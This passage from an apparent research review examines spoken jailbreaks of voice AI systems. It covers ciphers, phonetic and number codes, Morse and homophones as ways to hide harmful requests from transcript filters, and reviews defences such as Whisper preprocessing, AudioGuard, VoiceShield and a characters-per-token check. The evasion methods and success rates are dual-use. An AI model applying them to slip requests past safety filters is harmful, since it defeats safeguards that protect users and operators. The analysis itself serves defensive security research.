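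Gemini could not decode ROT-13 and almost never gave harmful answers to requests written in it. GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request but rarely complied, which Handa and colleagues attribute to safety training on well-known encodings. The most successful ciphers were ones the model could read but that its safety training probably did not cover. When the researchers applied two ciphers in turn, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose to 78%. None of the other models they tested could decode the doubly encoded requests.

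A model can answer an encoded request without decoding every letter. Gemini fully decoded only 8% of the reversed requests but gave harmful answers to 66%, because models often recover part of a sentence and infer the rest. In a separate test with harmless sentences, decoding success fell by about 23 percentage points on average when the hidden text was random characters instead of English. The models were evidently guessing from the patterns of the language as well as applying the cipher's rule.

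*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) concludes that models decode only ciphers that are common in their training text, such as Morse and the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. The swapped-word cipher is not common, but its prompt included the key, so the model only had to look up whole words. Decoding without a key is much harder, and the models tested in *Rashid* (2026) could not undo an unknown letter-substitution cipher when they also didn't know the language of the original text. An attacker therefore normally has to use a familiar cipher or supply the key, and in a spoken attack the transcription must also preserve the key.

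Ciphers still worked against text systems in August 2026, when a researcher used encrypted instructions to get past the safeguards of Grok and Google's Gemini, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

### What a speaker can do with a code

No published study appears to have tested letter ciphers, number codes or phonetic alphabets as spoken jailbreaks. The closest test is by Yang and colleagues, who tried plain spelling on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The transcripts in this table are predictions based on tests of recognisers with harmless speech, and the last column also draws on results for typed ciphers.

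| Code for "garden" | What the speaker says | Likely transcript | Can a language model recover "garden"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar cipher, "jdughq", as a word | "jud-huck" | Judd Huck | No |
| Caesar cipher, letter by letter | "jay, dee, you, gee, aitch, cue" | J D U G H Q | Yes, if most letters are right |
| Position in the alphabet | "seven, one, eighteen, four, five, fourteen" | 7 1 18 4 5 14 | Probably |
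| Phonetic alphabet | "golf, alfa, romeo, delta, echo, november" | Golf Alfa Romeo Delta Echo November | Yes |

### Ciphertext pronounced as words

Most ciphertext has no natural pronunciation. A speaker has to invent one for "jdughq", and the recogniser will probably transcribe it as familiar words. The recogniser has no record of the contexts in which an unknown word occurs, as *Learning New Words from Unlabeled Test Data in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) explains, so it is unlikely to write one.

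Each replacement makes the message harder to decode. For example, if the transcript contains "Judd Huck", moving every letter back three places gives "Graa Erzh". The recogniser has removed the cipher without restoring the original word, so the filter and the language model both receive nonsense.

Reversed words may sometimes survive transcription. "Garden" backwards is "nedrag", which is easy to say, and the transcript "Ned rag" keeps the letters in order. Even if the transcript has "net rag", it reverses to "garten", which is close to the original. But "plant" backwards is "tnalp", which is about as hard to pronounce as most ciphertext, and a full request would contain many such words.

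### Ciphertext read symbol by symbol

Reading each symbol separately avoids the problem of pronunciation, but it removes context that the recogniser would otherwise use. In an ordinary sentence, the neighbouring words help to identify an unclear sound, whereas the letters before "g" in "j, d, u, g, h, q" don't help to distinguish it from "d" or "b".

Low error rates on ordinary speech are therefore a poor guide to how well a recogniser preserves exact values. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), leading recognisers have a word error rate of around 4.4%. In *VoiceCodeBench*, Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026) measured how well 19 recogniser set-ups preserved 1,482 exact values in recordings of workplace speech. The set-up with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, ranked twelfth at preserving the values.

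The benchmark accepted a transcript if it held enough information to recover the value, whatever the formatting. This is close to what a language model needs from a code. The average results across all 19 set-ups were:

| Kind of value | Preserved |
|---|---|
| Numbers, dates, amounts and measurements | 93.7% |
| Acronyms, spelled-out sequences and specialist terms | 92.1% |
| Reference numbers, product codes and account numbers | 87.3% |
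| Commands, file paths and other computer code | 69.1% |
| Web and network addresses | 65.9% |

Baumgartner and colleagues do not report spelled-out sequences separately, so the second row is only a rough guide to letter names. The low scores for code and web addresses matter for ciphers that produce punctuation. Replacing each letter of "flour" with the key to its right gives "g;pit", and the speaker has to say "semicolon". The recogniser may write the word or the symbol, or leave out both.

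Digits are easier, but general-purpose recognisers can still turn them into ordinary words. Chhablani, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Digits micro-model for accurate and secure transactions*, give the example of "twelve six" transcribed as "well fix". They trained a small recogniser that could not make that mistake because its vocabulary contained only 33 words used in saying numbers. Its error rate on spoken numbers was 1.8%, compared with 5.8% for Whisper. Newer recognisers may do better than that version of Whisper, but *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that errors in real services still fall mainly on names, numbers and addresses.

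Formatting can also merge the numbers in a code. If software joins "7 1 18 4 5 14" into "71184514", the string has six possible readings, including "garden" and "gardead". A language model could probably pick out the English word, especially with the rest of the sentence to go on. If the code stood for random characters, the model could not restore the spaces by guessing.

Synthetic voices can swap characters as well as drop them. In *EVA-Bench*, one voice system read the booking code "ZKLX8E" as "ZKLXIE" and began another code with "D" instead of "G".

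### How errors add up

If a recogniser gets each symbol right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n symbols arrive intact is:

P(all correct) = pⁿ

The table applies this to three levels of accuracy. The lowest corresponds roughly to Whisper's 5.8% error rate on spoken numbers.

| Accuracy per symbol | 6 symbols | 30 symbols | 300 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 70% | 17% | under 0.001% |
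| 98% | 89% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 74% |

Thirty symbols make a short phrase, and 300 make a request of about 50 words. To transcribe a 300-symbol message without errors half the time, the recogniser would need about 99.8% accuracy per symbol.

An accuracy of 98% is plausible for clear speech. Mansoor and colleagues found error rates between 0.8% and 2.5% on ordinary words in normal speech. The 87.3% accuracy for reference numbers and similar identifiers would correspond to about 98.3% per character if a typical identifier had eight characters and errors were independent.

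Independence means that an error in one symbol doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. Real errors tend to cluster, because a burst of noise can ruin several symbols in a row and some speakers are harder to transcribe throughout. In an extreme case, 98% of recordings might come through perfectly and the other 2% be entirely wrong. The average symbol accuracy would still be 98%, but 98% of the 300-symbol messages would arrive intact.

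Measured errors cluster somewhat, but not to that extreme. In the densest recordings in *VoiceCodeBench*, which contained seven or eight values each, recognisers got 84.8% of the values right. If errors were independent, about 30% of those recordings would have no mistakes, but 41.4% had none. Part of the gap comes from pooling good and bad recognisers. Ray and Barres found a similar pattern when voice agents collected three items in one call. The agents got 75% of individual items right. If errors were independent, they would have got all three right in 42% of calls, but they did so in 53%.

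The formula also assumes that every symbol matters, which is true of only some codes. Spelled English tolerates errors because a model can often infer the intended word. Suppose a model can repair one wrong letter in any five-letter word. At 98% accuracy per letter, its chance of recovering six such words (30 letters) rises from 55% to 98%. For 300 letters, it rises from 0.2% to 79%.

Ciphertext gets less of this help, and the amount depends on the cipher:

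- **Caesar cipher:** one wrong letter spoils one letter of the message. If the recogniser writes "b" for "g", "jdughq" becomes "jdubhq", which decodes to "garyen". A model can still guess "garden", but only after decoding.
- **Base64:** each character carries part of one or two letters, and a missing character misaligns everything after it. Capitals matter too. "Garden" in lower case is "Z2FyZGVu", but "z2fyzgvu" decodes to a meaningless string.
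- **Modern encryption:** a single wrong character can make a whole block of text unreadable, and an error in the key usually ruins the entire message.

Base64 distinguishes capitals from small letters, so a spoken Base64 message needs the word "capital" before many of its letters, which makes it longer and adds chances for error. Morse avoids this problem because, as *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (2024) notes, it does not make that distinction.

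### Phonetic alphabets

A phonetic alphabet uses a word for each letter, so "garden" becomes "golf, alfa, romeo, delta, echo, november". Standard spelling doesn't block this trick, because a perfect transcript contains every code word, and small changes such as "alpha" for "alfa" don't affect the message. A keyword filter that looks for "garden" won't find it in the transcript.

The organisations that designed these alphabets wanted them to work over bad radio links. Edwards, in *Testing the November Alfa Tango Oscar Spelling Alphabet*, explains that letter names are short and sound alike, so a listener who misses one sound may be unable to identify the letter. Longer words are easier to recognise when a sound is lost. If the "g" of "golf" is missing, for example, the listener can still identify the word because no other word in the standard alphabet ends in "olf". Edwards also proposes a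 requirement missing from the papers on the subject, that listeners should not confuse a code word with its everyday meaning, which is a mistake a text filter could also make.

The best evidence on transcription comes from Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*. They used synthetic speech to read 60 random New Jersey licence plates in the phonetic alphabet, passed the recordings through two radio encodings and added bursts of digital errors. Twenty-nine people and three recogniser set-ups then transcribed the plates. Random plates are a good test because the previous letters don't help predict the next one.

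Without added errors, the large version of Whisper did about as well as people, but people outperformed it as the bursts grew longer. Google's recogniser was significantly worse than people in every condition. Janak and colleagues converted each transcript back into a plate by matching every word to the most similar word in the phonetic alphabet, so a transcript with "gulf" could still yield "G". A language model that recognises the alphabet could make the same repair, so the transcript does not need to be perfect.

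Tests on aviation speech suggest that an attacker with a poor connection may have less success. In *ATCCaps* (2026), a version of Whisper adapted to air traffic control had a word error rate of 14.9%, and the remaining errors were often in long call signs.

*Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (Nareddy, Ternus and Niebling, 2025) describes a clean-up step that turned code words back into letters, such as "DELTA" into "D", presumably because code words appeared in the transcripts being compared. If a voice product ran such a step before its filter, the filter would receive separate letters, as it does with ordinary spelling.

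The speaker doesn't have to use the standard words. Edwards cites a 1959 report by the International Civil Aviation Organization that listed 203 spelling alphabets, and callers often improvise. "Grape, apple, river, daisy, egg, nut" also spells "garden". The recogniser would transcribe these words easily, but a model would need to detect the pattern or receive an instruction to take the first letters.

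Ordinary words can stand for bits as well as letters. The designers of PGPfone, a program for encrypted phone calls, wanted a list in which each word stood for a fixed number of bits. *Isolated-Word Confusion Metrics and the PGPfone Alphabet* describes how choosing the words carefully could also help listeners detect errors. In a list of 256 words, each word could represent eight bits, enough for any character in a simple text file.

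The swapped-word cipher that Handa and colleagues tested also consists of dictionary words, which a speech recogniser would tend to write correctly, so transcription gives little reason to expect it to fail. In typed prompts, it was at least as effective as any other single cipher on GPT-4o and Gemini. That result does not establish that it would work by voice, where the speaker would also have to explain the key.

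### Morse and other sound codes

Morse code can reach a system as typed dots and dashes, as the spoken words "dot" and "dash", or as tones. Language models handle the typed form fairly well because it appears often in their training text, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025). A speaker who spells "garden" aloud as 14 dots and dashes faces the same difficulties as anyone reading out symbols, and the transcript must also preserve the gaps between letters.

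Tones are different because they contain no words. A speech recogniser would probably leave them out or write something unrelated. Some systems also discard audio that doesn't resemble speech before recognition starts. Mansoor and colleagues tested a version of Whisper with such a speech detector. Its error rate was 1.0% on normal speech but 42.9% on whispered speech, mostly because the detector dropped audio. The detector would probably drop tones too.

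An end-to-end speech model receives the tones, but so far that has not been enough to decode Morse. Hughes and colleagues considered Morse as a spoken jailbreak in 2024 and found that Gemini 1.5 models could not read it, even when given examples. The models typically described a series of beeps without reliably telling long ones from short ones.

*AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave five newer models a recording of the Morse signal for every letter, along with example words, and asked them to decode new words. All five, including Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0%. On single letters, Qwen3-Omni got 11.5% right, while two older Qwen models scored 3.8%, no better than random guessing. These percentages match three and one correct out of 26, so the difference may reflect very few answers.

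The failure seems to come from measuring time rather than from decoding sounds in general. In another task, Qwen3-Omni received two different percussive sounds labelled A and B, followed by a sequence of three, and gave the correct order 89% of the time. A code built from distinct sounds might therefore work better than one built from long and short tones, though not reliably. Five A-or-B sounds are enough to represent any letter, so "garden" would need 30. If accuracy stayed the same and errors were independent, the model would get all 30 right about 31% of the time.

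If a future end-to-end model could read Morse in audio, transcript filters would miss the message, because the transcript would be empty or contain a few unrelated words.

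## Homophones

The code words of a phonetic alphabet survive transcription because they are dictionary words. Homophones such as "flour" and "flower" are also dictionary words, so a recogniser can't choose between them by preferring standard spelling.

Homophones can help either the attacker or the filter. Someone who wants to hide "flour" from a text filter can type "flower". Reading the sentence aloud may undo this disguise, because the two words sound the same and the speech recogniser may write "flour". But the recogniser may also write "flower" when a speaker means "flour", and a filter that searches for "flour" will then miss it.

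### How context chooses between "flour" and "flower"

When two words sound the same, the recogniser has to choose between them by context. In *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017), a recogniser that outputs sounds instead of letters needs a separate language model to tell "I" from "eye". Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, studied French homophones such as "livre" ("book") and "livres" ("books"), where a nearby article or pronoun shows which is right. The encoder picked up these cues in recognisers that had no decoder, but in those that had one, the decoder did most of this work.

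Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks "Where should I keep the flour?" and that "flour" is three times as probable as "flower" with no earlier context. An earlier remark about baking multiplies that ratio by 50, and one about a garden centre divides it by 30.

| Said just before the question | Odds of "flour" to "flower" | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 to 1 | flour |
| "I'm going to bake bread." | 150 to 1 | flour |
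| "I've been to the garden centre." | 1 to 10 | flower |
| Both remarks | 5 to 1 | flour |

The last row assumes that the two remarks affect the odds independently. In the third row, the speaker gave misleading context, by accident or on purpose. They pronounced every word normally, so a recogniser that identified sounds more accurately would make the same mistake.

In a cascaded system, however, the language model receives the same misleading context. Given "flower" and a remark about a garden centre, it will probably explain where to put a flower. The trick works only if the language model receives a clue that the recogniser didn't use. This can happen because Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time, while the language model may receive the whole conversation, including a mention of bread several minutes earlier. A filter also receives that clue if it reads the whole conversation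 rather than checking each message separately.

English also has few suitable words. "Garden" has no exact homophone, and a forbidden word would need one that is harmless and plausible in the same sentence.

### Predictable confusions on Amazon Alexa

Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues (2018), in *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, measured how reliably a speech recogniser mistakes one word for another. They studied a different attack, aimed at the person speaking. Other companies can add apps, called skills, to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and users open them by name. An attacker can register a skill under a name that Alexa tends to transcribe when users say another skill's name, so someone who asks for "Sail" might get the attacker's "Sale".

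The researchers built an Alexa skill that returned Alexa's raw transcripts. They played it 11,460 recordings of single words, covering 188 words and 60 speakers from six dialect regions of the United States. They played each recording 50 times because Alexa's transcripts of the same recording sometimes varied. Alexa transcribed the right word in 68.9% of the transcripts.

Alexa made predictable errors on 24 of the 188 words (12.8%), meaning that it got the word wrong more than half the time and a single wrong answer made up more than half of the errors. For eight of the 24, the wrong answer was a homophone, such as "sale" for "sail". For another ten, it differed from the right word by one sound, such as "what" for "wet". Alexa also misspelled "preferably" as "preferrably", so its spelling was not always standard.

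Kumar and colleagues then tested whether these errors would open the wrong skill. They used half of the speakers to find 27 confusable words and the other half to test them, in a developer environment that kept the fake skills away from the public. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 words. Success varied widely, even among words that sound the same:

| Skill the speaker asked for | Wrong skill | Attempts that opened it |
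|---|---|---|
| Sell | Cell | 100% |
| Sail | Sale | 95.0% |
| Calm | Com | 67.9% |
| Outshine | Outshyne | 21.2% |
| Main | Maine | 3.1% |
| Boil | Boyle | 0% |

The last row is surprising because Alexa had never transcribed "boil" correctly as a single word, and 94.3% of its errors were "Boyle". The confusion disappeared when "boil" was the name of a skill. The researchers could not explain this, but the result suggests that which homophone a recogniser outputs can depend on the task as well as the neighbouring words.

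Accent also affects which words sound alike. Asking for "Pin" opened "Pen" in 26.3% of attempts by speakers from the Midland region, compared with 10.0% overall.

Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2018, but comparing Alexa's results with the low error rates that Mansoor and colleagues found in late 2026 exaggerates the progress. The newer systems transcribed whole messages, while Alexa had to identify words with no context. More accurate recognition of sounds should have made confusions like "wet" and "what" rarer, but it can't separate "sail" from "sale", which sound the same. Newer recognisers built around large language models may make better use of the surrounding words, but they still have to guess when a homophone is spoken on its own.

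Skill names are easier to protect than conversation because they can be checked against a list, while a chatbot has no comparable list of what a caller is likely to say. Kumar and colleagues suggested that Amazon compare the pronunciation of each new name with those already registered. A later defence, *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022), secured 90.83% of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of 19.83%.

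### Chinese homophones and text moderation

Chinese has many more homophones than English, and each character stands for one syllable. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) note that "shì" can represent dozens of characters, including those for "is", "matter" and "city". They collected 365 homophones that people use in place of other words on Chinese social media. The table shows three of them, with predictions of what a recogniser would write if someone read the typed form aloud.

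| Intended word | Typed instead | Sound | Likely transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 焦虑 (anxiety) | 蕉绿 (banana-green) | The same | Anxiety, because "banana-green" is not a standard word |
| 悲剧 (tragedy) | 杯具 (cup) | The same | Either, depending on context |
| 压力 (pressure) | 鸭梨 (a kind of pear) | The second tone differs | Either, because the tone favours "pear" and the context may favour "pressure" |

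Standard spelling removes the first disguise. The second presents the same problem as "flour" and "flower".

Many of these substitutions are jokes, but people also use them to get past moderation. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) studies phrases like the one in its title, which customers use to disguise complaints in online reviews. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) links the practice to censorship based on lists of forbidden words.

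Xiao and colleagues took 4,582 social media posts, about half of them offensive, and replaced roughly 30% of the characters in each with homophones. They measured detection with the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for offensive and harmless posts. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.796 to 0.727, and the reported score for a simple word list fell from 0.300 to 0.003. A filter that passed every post would score about 0.33 on this measure, so the researchers probably calculated the 0.003 differently. However they calculated it, a word list would miss any forbidden word that a homophone had replaced.

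Later studies report the share of toxic posts that each model detected. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on eight disguises. When the instructions were in Chinese, homophones were the hardest disguise for eight of the nine models, although human readers rated the disguised posts 4.2 out of 5 for readability. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on posts written by a language model.

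| Study | Model | Detected before substitution | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | o3-mini | 91.8% | 48.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 81.3% | 49.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen-turbo | 90.6% | 68.1% |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Kang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.1% | 28.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.9% | 20.5% |
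| Kang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 47.0% |

The newer models start much lower because Kang and colleagues had trained their generator to imply abuse without stating it, so most posts got past GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro before any characters changed. The small further drops could mean that newer models handle homophones better, or that the posts they still caught were unusually easy to recognise.

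Both studies used software to make the substitutions, whereas *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, half of them offensive. People often choose words that sound only roughly like the original, which makes the original harder to recover. The best model, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.672 and caught 54.4% of the offensive posts.

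Giving a model the pronunciation can help. When Guo and colleagues added pinyin to each post, the share of offensive posts that GPT-4o caught rose from 43.6% to 50.0%. In earlier tests by Xiao and colleagues, pinyin slightly raised GPT-4o's score on disguised posts, from 0.727 to 0.741. Their conclusion that pinyin makes detection worse was true of the smaller models they trained, but not of GPT-4o on these posts.

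*Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) presents a filter that compares text with a list of toxic words by sound. It marks a possible match when every character in a stretch of text sounds like its counterpart in a listed word. A filter for English transcripts could use the same method to treat "flower" as a possible "flour". It would then need a second step to decide which word the speaker meant, or it would also block people who meant "flower".

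### Can the language model recover the word when the filter can't?

A wrong homophone in the transcript helps an attacker only if the language model works out the intended word and the filter doesn't. The evidence here comes from typed homophones rather than speech recognisers' mistakes.

Ma and colleagues asked four models to restore the original words behind their 365 internet homophones. When the homophones were shown without a surrounding sentence, DeepSeek-R1 restored 83.3%, o3-mini 62.2%, Qwen2.5-7B 21.6% and Llama 3.1-8B 5.2%. Developers often choose small models as filters because they are fast and cheap. If Llama were the filter and DeepSeek-R1 the assistant, at least 78% of the words (83.3% minus 5.2%) would be restored by the assistant but not by the filter, even if DeepSeek-R1 restored every word that Llama did.

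This ability depends partly on memory. When the researchers replaced the familiar homophones with new ones that sounded similar, DeepSeek-R1's average fell to 51.4% and o3-mini's to 37.3%. Adding a sentence of context to the original homophones improved the results.

Yue, Shen and Lu (2026), in *Phun-Bench*, designed a test that models could not solve from memory. They rewrote four-character Chinese idioms as nonsense with the same pronunciation and asked models for the original. They also separately tested two easier steps, which were writing down the pronunciation of the nonsense and naming the idiom from its pronunciation. Multiplying the two success rates estimates how often a model would find the idiom if it worked from the pronunciation. A third test used puns in full sentences.

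| Model | Idiom recovered directly | Estimate through pronunciation | Word behind a pun recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 15.2% | 79.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 94.2% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% | 99.6% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 100% | 81.3% |

People scored close to 100%. The models had learned the pronunciations but often failed to use them unless prompted to. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, had the smallest gap between the first two columns. An assistant with time to reason may therefore recover a word that a quick filter misses, even if their models are similar in size.

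A filter doesn't always need to recover the intended word. In the pun test, every model found the odd word in at least 90% of sentences, and a filter could treat such a word as a warning sign. Using this sign would also flag plenty of innocent text. The harmless half of the RedNote posts contained the same kinds of substitution, mostly from wordplay or typing errors.

Typed wordplay is probably easier to decode than a speech recogniser's mistake. "Banana-green" makes no sense in a sentence about exams, so the reader looks for another word. A recogniser picks the homophone that suits the context, so its mistakes tend to look normal. If "Where should I keep the flour?" follows a remark about a garden centre, the recogniser may write "flower", and nothing in the transcript would reveal the error to the filter or the language model.

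End-to-end speech models face the same ambiguity, because homophones sound identical in the audio. Yue and colleagues gave spoken word comparisons to one such model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, and found from its reasoning that it often transcribed the audio first, sometimes mistaking words for similar-sounding ones, and then compared the words in pinyin. If a product also sends the audio to a separate recogniser for filtering, the recogniser and the model can interpret a homophone differently, so the filter may check "flower" while the model answers a question about flour.

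## Placing a recogniser and a text filter in front of a speech model

An end-to-end speech model can interpret a spoken word as "flour" while a filter checks a transcript that has "flower". A developer can remove this mismatch by transcribing the audio first and giving the speech model only the text, which makes the product a cascaded system. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) tried Whisper as a preprocessing step for Qwen2-Audio, and the results depended heavily on the type of attack.

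### Whisper in front of Qwen2-Audio

AEGIS is a defence inside the speech model. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity partway through and, if it detects a risk, activates added components that make a refusal more likely. Liao and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, including a large version of Whisper and a system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests. They mention no text filter and don't explain how they gave the transcript to the model, so the Whisper column below probably shows the effect of transcription alone. The first three rows give the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classed as unsafe.

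| Test set | No defence | Whisper first | Defensive prompt | AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AJailBench: text jailbreaks read aloud | 12.55% | 12.15% | 9.73% | 0.80% |
| JALMBench: varied voices and spelled words | 16.70% | 31.09% | 26.96% | 0.80% |
| SACRED-Bench: several speakers | 42.45% | 3.17% | 33.94% | 0.00% |
| Change in refusals of harmless questions, in percentage points | – | +1.40 | +12.00 | +5.30 |

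Whisper had its largest effect on the recordings with several speakers, which spread a harmful request across a conversation. Perhaps Qwen2-Audio recognised the request more easily in writing. But Whisper doesn't normally label speakers, so the transcript may also have merged their words and led the model to give irrelevant answers, which this test counts as safe, just like refusals.

The change of 0.4 points on AJailBench amounts to about six answers if the test used all 1,490 recordings. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) built this benchmark from jailbreak prompts that had worked on ChatGPT, read aloud by Google's software. Most of these jailbreaks depend on their wording, which a transcript preserves, so a small change is unsurprising. Some of the machine-generated prompts contained jumbled words resembling typing errors, which the software spelled out instead of reading as words. The benchmark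 therefore includes some spelled-out strings by accident, but not as a separate group.

### Why spelling may not explain the rise

The JALMBench result looks like evidence that transcription helps spelled-word jailbreaks, but the test set combined 246 spelled-word items with 700 recordings in varied voices. Liao and colleagues report only the combined figure, which rose by 14.4 percentage points. If the test kept those proportions, the changes in the two groups must satisfy:

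14.4 = 0.26 × s + 0.74 × v

Here s is the change for spelled words and v the change for varied voices, both in percentage points. If spelled words caused the whole rise, their rate went up by about 55 points, and if varied voices did, theirs went up by about 19. The two rates could also have moved in opposite directions, since a fall of 10 points for spelled words would imply a rise of 23 for varied voices.

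A rise of 55 points is possible only if the attack with spelled words started at a success rate of 45% or lower, but Peng and colleagues measured 72% for the same attack on the same model in JALMBench. That rate is also too high for the new test, because spelled words alone would then make 18.7% of all the answers unsafe, more than the 16.70% that Liao and colleagues found for the whole set. The two studies used different judges, and the original attack also needed typed instructions, which Liao and colleagues don't mention.

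Transcription may not be the main cause. The defensive prompt left the audio unchanged, yet the unsafe rate on this set rose by about 10 points. Two other defences without transcription raised it to 26.32% and 22.73%. Something about these items evidently makes Qwen2-Audio's answers sensitive to changes in its set-up.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen2-Audio understands requests better from a clean transcript. It answered fewer than half of JALMBench's spoken quiz questions correctly, so it may also have misheard some of the harmful requests, which it could understand and answer once they were transcribed. Separate results for the two groups, with the transcripts and a count of irrelevant answers, would show which explanation is right.

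### A filter trained on recognisers' mistakes

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) puts a text filter after the recogniser. The system has two parts that run side by side. One detects sounds such as gunfire and particular voices, including children's. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and passes the transcript to TextGuard, a small language model that labels it as safe or assigns it to one of 15 risk categories.

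A filter trained only on clean text may fail on transcripts with wrong words and missing punctuation. To prepare TextGuard for this, Kang and colleagues converted some of its training text to speech and transcribed it with a recogniser. This raised TextGuard's average accuracy on two sets of recordings from 91.7% to 94.8%, cutting its errors by more than a third. The recordings included harmless speech on sensitive subjects, so a filter could not score well by blocking everything.

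The harmful examples were also difficult, because the researchers had kept only those that an ordinary transcript filter missed. But TextGuard had learned the same risk categories that the researchers used to build the benchmark, which gave it an advantage. On three collections from other researchers, its accuracy ranged from 84.9% to 89.5%.

This training should help with the accidental errors that hide harmful words from a filter, but it would probably do little against deliberate codes. Ordinary sentences converted to speech and back pick up a few mistakes, but they seldom contain "g a r d e n" or "golf alfa romeo". The conversion would also turn "gardan" into "garden", removing the misspelling from the training text. Developers who want a filter to recognise spoken codes would need to add examples of people speaking them.

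### VoiceShield does not read the transcript

Another guard for voice systems sounds as if it would test the same arrangement, but it does not use the transcript. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a classifier works from the output of Whisper's encoder, before the decoder has written any text. It averages that output over the whole recording:

h = (1/T) × Σ eₜ

Here eₜ is the encoder's description of moment t, and T is the number of moments. A small classifier uses the average, h, to label the recording as malicious or not. The decoder writes a transcript at the same time, but the classifier doesn't use it. Classification takes about a tenth of a second on a mid-range graphics card, or about a third of a second if the system also produces the transcript.

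Averaging is a poor way to detect a spelled word because it can lose the order of the letters. "Garden" and "danger" contain the same six letters, so if each moment's description depended only on the sound at that moment, spelling either word would produce the same average. Whisper's encoder also takes the surrounding sound into account, so the average keeps some information about order, but the classifier would have to recover the word from that information without joining the letters.

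Feng and colleagues included VoiceShield and a defensive prompt in their tests of ten open-source speech models. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded, averaged over the models. Two of the attacks used 20 versions of each request, and a request counted as a success if at least one version worked.

| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
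| Request read aloud | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Familiar jailbreak wording | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request placed among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Varied voices and languages, 20 versions | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Altered sound, 20 versions | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average of the rows above | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

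VoiceShield stopped nearly all the attacks that used familiar jailbreak wording, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, and its training recordings contained many such phrases. It did little against a harmful request surrounded by harmless tasks, perhaps because averaging weakens anything that takes up only part of a recording. The classifier also processes only the first 30 seconds of audio, so it would miss a later request unless the developer split the recording.

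The result for varied voices mostly reflects the languages spoken, because VoiceShield was trained only on English and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings in that test were in English. Feng and colleagues did not test a multilingual recogniser followed by a multilingual text filter, which might have done much better.

VoiceShield wrongly flagged only 1 of 647 safe clips in its developers' tests, but in the later study it raised refusals of harmless requests by almost 14 percentage points. The developers' safe clips were requests such as setting a timer, which are easy to tell apart from an attack. The later study used harmless requests from a jailbreak benchmark, some of them on sensitive subjects.

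The defensive prompt reduced attacks much further, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests. In another study, the prompt that Liao and colleagues used on Qwen2-Audio had a much weaker effect. No published test appears to have combined a recogniser, a text filter and requests deliberately spoken in code, so a filter's performance on these transcripts can only be estimated from tests on typed text.

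### Counting characters per token

The filter can start by checking whether a transcript looks like ordinary language. Zychlinski and Kainan divide the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. Disguised text scores lower because it breaks into more tokens. The English passage they ran through GPT-4o's tokeniser averages 4.8 characters per token, and the same passage in cipher averages 2.1.

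They tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each: leetspeak, reversed text, a Caesar cipher, Base64 and binary code. The best threshold ranged from 2.69 for Qwen 3's tokeniser to 2.92 for GPT-4o's. Treating anything below the threshold as disguised classified more than 99% of the prompts correctly.

The figures below show the test applied to spoken codes. The token counts are estimates because they depend on the tokeniser. They assume that each spaced letter and the space before it form one token, and that up to three of the code words split into two tokens each.

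| Transcript | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| garden | 6 | 1 | 6.0 |
| g a r d e n | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 7 1 18 4 5 14 | 13 | 6 to 11 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| golf alfa romeo delta echo november | 35 | 6 to 9 | 3.9 to 5.8 |

The test should flag any word that the recogniser writes as spaced letters. Each token then holds one letter and one space, so the average can't exceed 2 characters, which is below every threshold. The test should also flag number codes, for much the same reason. The phonetic alphabet should pass because its code words are ordinary words, most of them long enough to keep the average high. Homophones would pass too, since "flower" is as normal a word as "flour".

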